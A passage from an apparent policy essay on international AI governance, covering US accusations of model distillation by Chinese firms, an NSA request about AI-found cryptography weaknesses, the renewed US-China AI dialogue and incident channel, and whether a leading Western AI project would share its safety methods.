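On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, doesn't require access to the original model's weights. It is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing products. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique. An unnamed American official said that the American government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people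 familiar with the Chinese developers thought it was one factor among several.

The agencies objected to something any paying customer can do on a small scale, which is to ask questions and keep the answers. A developer can make distillation harder by limiting how much each customer may ask, checking who customers are, and hiding the model's reasoning. These measures also hinder foreign safety researchers, who send thousands of strange questions and want to see how the model reached its answers. A coalition that gave outsiders only restricted access to its models would have the same problem, and it might restrict access further because it would have a larger lead to protect.

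The second case concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the companies announced no pause and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

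This weakness is in a cipher rather than an AI system, so it is only indirect evidence about AI safety knowledge. But it raises the same problems as the broken filter. Banks and hospitals in other countries may depend on the same mathematics, and a full description would help attackers before anyone had fixed the weakness. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

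Both of these companies restricted their findings, so having separate companies doesn't guarantee openness. But the agency had to ask them. In a government-controlled project, officials could order a pause, and the public might never hear about it. A defender of the project could answer that safety sometimes requires this, but people outside would still learn less.

### Official contacts between the United States and China

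The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The delegations were poorly matched, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, because Washington sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks as one way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that the channel ended when the American administration changed. In September 2026, Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without such talks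 while incidents multiplied.

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. China's commerce ministry confirmed that the first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The session took place within about two weeks of the American accusation about distillation.

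Later that month, at a summit in Washington, the governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". In a speech in November, Bessent said the channel would let either side warn the other promptly of a serious incident. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives a similar account.

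When the leaders met again in Shenzhen that month, they agreed, according to Bessent, that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

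Washington has therefore been trying to keep chips and model outputs from China while arranging to exchange warnings with it. This fits the study of rivals fairly well, because a warning or a shared principle gives away little, whereas chips and large collections of model outputs help a competitor build its own models. Bessent's plan to compare test methods goes further, into one of the harder areas. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina also favors technical exchanges on testing, but considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and wants to stick to narrow subjects where both countries clearly share a risk.

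It is too early to say whether the incident channel will work. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the Chinese announcement was only a page long and gave few details. The two sides will need to agree on what counts as an incident. The first AI talks were part of the trade negotiations, so a dispute over tariffs could interrupt further talks. The countries' trade truce expires in January 2027, and Washington was reportedly planning new tariffs in late November, according to Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in December.

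A channel between two governments also leaves out everyone else. China's foreign ministry says it will keep talking to the United States but wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Kenya or Brazil might prefer a UN forum too, since neither would hear a warning that passed only between Washington and Beijing.

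A single Western project under government control could make such a channel more useful, because the government should learn of the project's incidents sooner. At present the US government can warn China only about incidents it knows of, and companies can be slow to report them, as OpenAI was with the Medicare breach. But the government would also have to be willing to pass the information on. If forming the project made China race harder, as Hadshar and Davidson expect, officials would have more reason to worry about what each warning revealed. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) discusses a long-running unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University and describes talks that rest on mutual interest without mutual trust. Mutual interest may be enough for a short warning, but it is a weak basis for explaining how a safeguard works.

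### Whether a secure lead would help

Someone who favours a coalition can reply that companies guard their safety methods because the race between them is close. A project with a large lead could share its methods, since nobody could use them to catch up in time. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing for a lead, but their argument supports part of this reply. They argue that no state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligent system, so every state has a reason to share a solution to the alignment problem. If one country published a method that worked, others would probably adopt it.

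This reply depends on the earlier inequality, rL > aV. In the illustration, the developer gained 2 from sharing a good safeguard but had an expected loss of 5, because sharing lowered its chance of winning a prize worth 50 by 0.10. If a secure lead reduced that 0.10 to 0.01, the expected loss would fall to 0.5 and the developer would share. But a government may value the prize much more than a company does, because it includes military power. If the prize were worth 500, the expected loss would be 5 again, and the government would not share the safeguard.

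A large lead might also lower the benefit of sharing. A country two years behind is less likely to build something catastrophic soon, so helping it can seem less urgent. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader that is too far ahead sometimes stops sharing for a similar reason.

History gives the reply little support. The United States had no nuclear rival in August 1946, when Congress passed an Act that stopped it sharing nuclear information even with Britain. It reopened the exchange after Sputnik had shaken its confidence. Fear of spies also influenced the Act, so the lead was not the only cause, but Congress plainly didn't conclude that the country was far enough ahead to be generous. The United States did publish the Smyth Report, a general account of how it had made the bomb, in August 1945, but one purpose of the report was to mark the limit of what people who had worked on the project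 could say in public.

Trump took the opposite view to the reply's supporters in September 2026. He told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead of China in AI and that he didn't want to integrate the two countries' efforts. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News. The remark was about AI in general, and he had just agreed to exchange warnings about incidents, so he may not have been thinking of safety methods. But a coalition's staff would need permission from leaders like him to publish anything sensitive.

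It is also unclear whether any project could get such a lead safely. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a "healthy lead" would let the United States spend some of the extra time on safety and then set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes both that China would wait while its rival pulled ahead and that American leaders would choose to use the lead for safety. The same objection applies to a coalition that plans to give away its safety methods later, because its lead might frighten China into racing or attacking before the methods were shared.

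### Rewards for good conduct

Another reply is that a coalition can trade with countries outside it, so it doesn't have to be generous. MacAskill's plan offers countries in good standing access to the project's models and a share of its equity. A country that expected to benefit might accept the project's limits, and safety knowledge could be part of the offer.

The United States tried something similar with nuclear power. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed what became Atoms for Peace, a programme in which America helped other countries build research reactors and trained their engineers in return for promises of peaceful use. Many countries learned to run a reactor this way. India received a reactor from Canada and heavy water for it from the United States, and used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. The suppliers could stop sending equipment and fuel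 after that, but Indian engineers would keep what they had learned.

Access to a model is easier to withdraw than knowledge, because the owner can close the account. Distillation weakens that advantage, since a country could save the model's answers while it had access and train its own model on them later. The coalition would be safest offering benefits that need renewing, such as computing time or a yearly share of profits.

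Safety warnings are a bad reward for good behavior. Under MacAskill's rules, a country loses its good standing if it trains frontier models without permission, but that country is also the one whose accidents could do the most harm. A coalition that shared warnings only with outsiders in good standing would therefore withhold them from the developer that most needed them. It could avoid this by sending urgent warnings to everyone and using only money, chips and model access as rewards. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September works more like this, since neither country had to stop training its own models to join.
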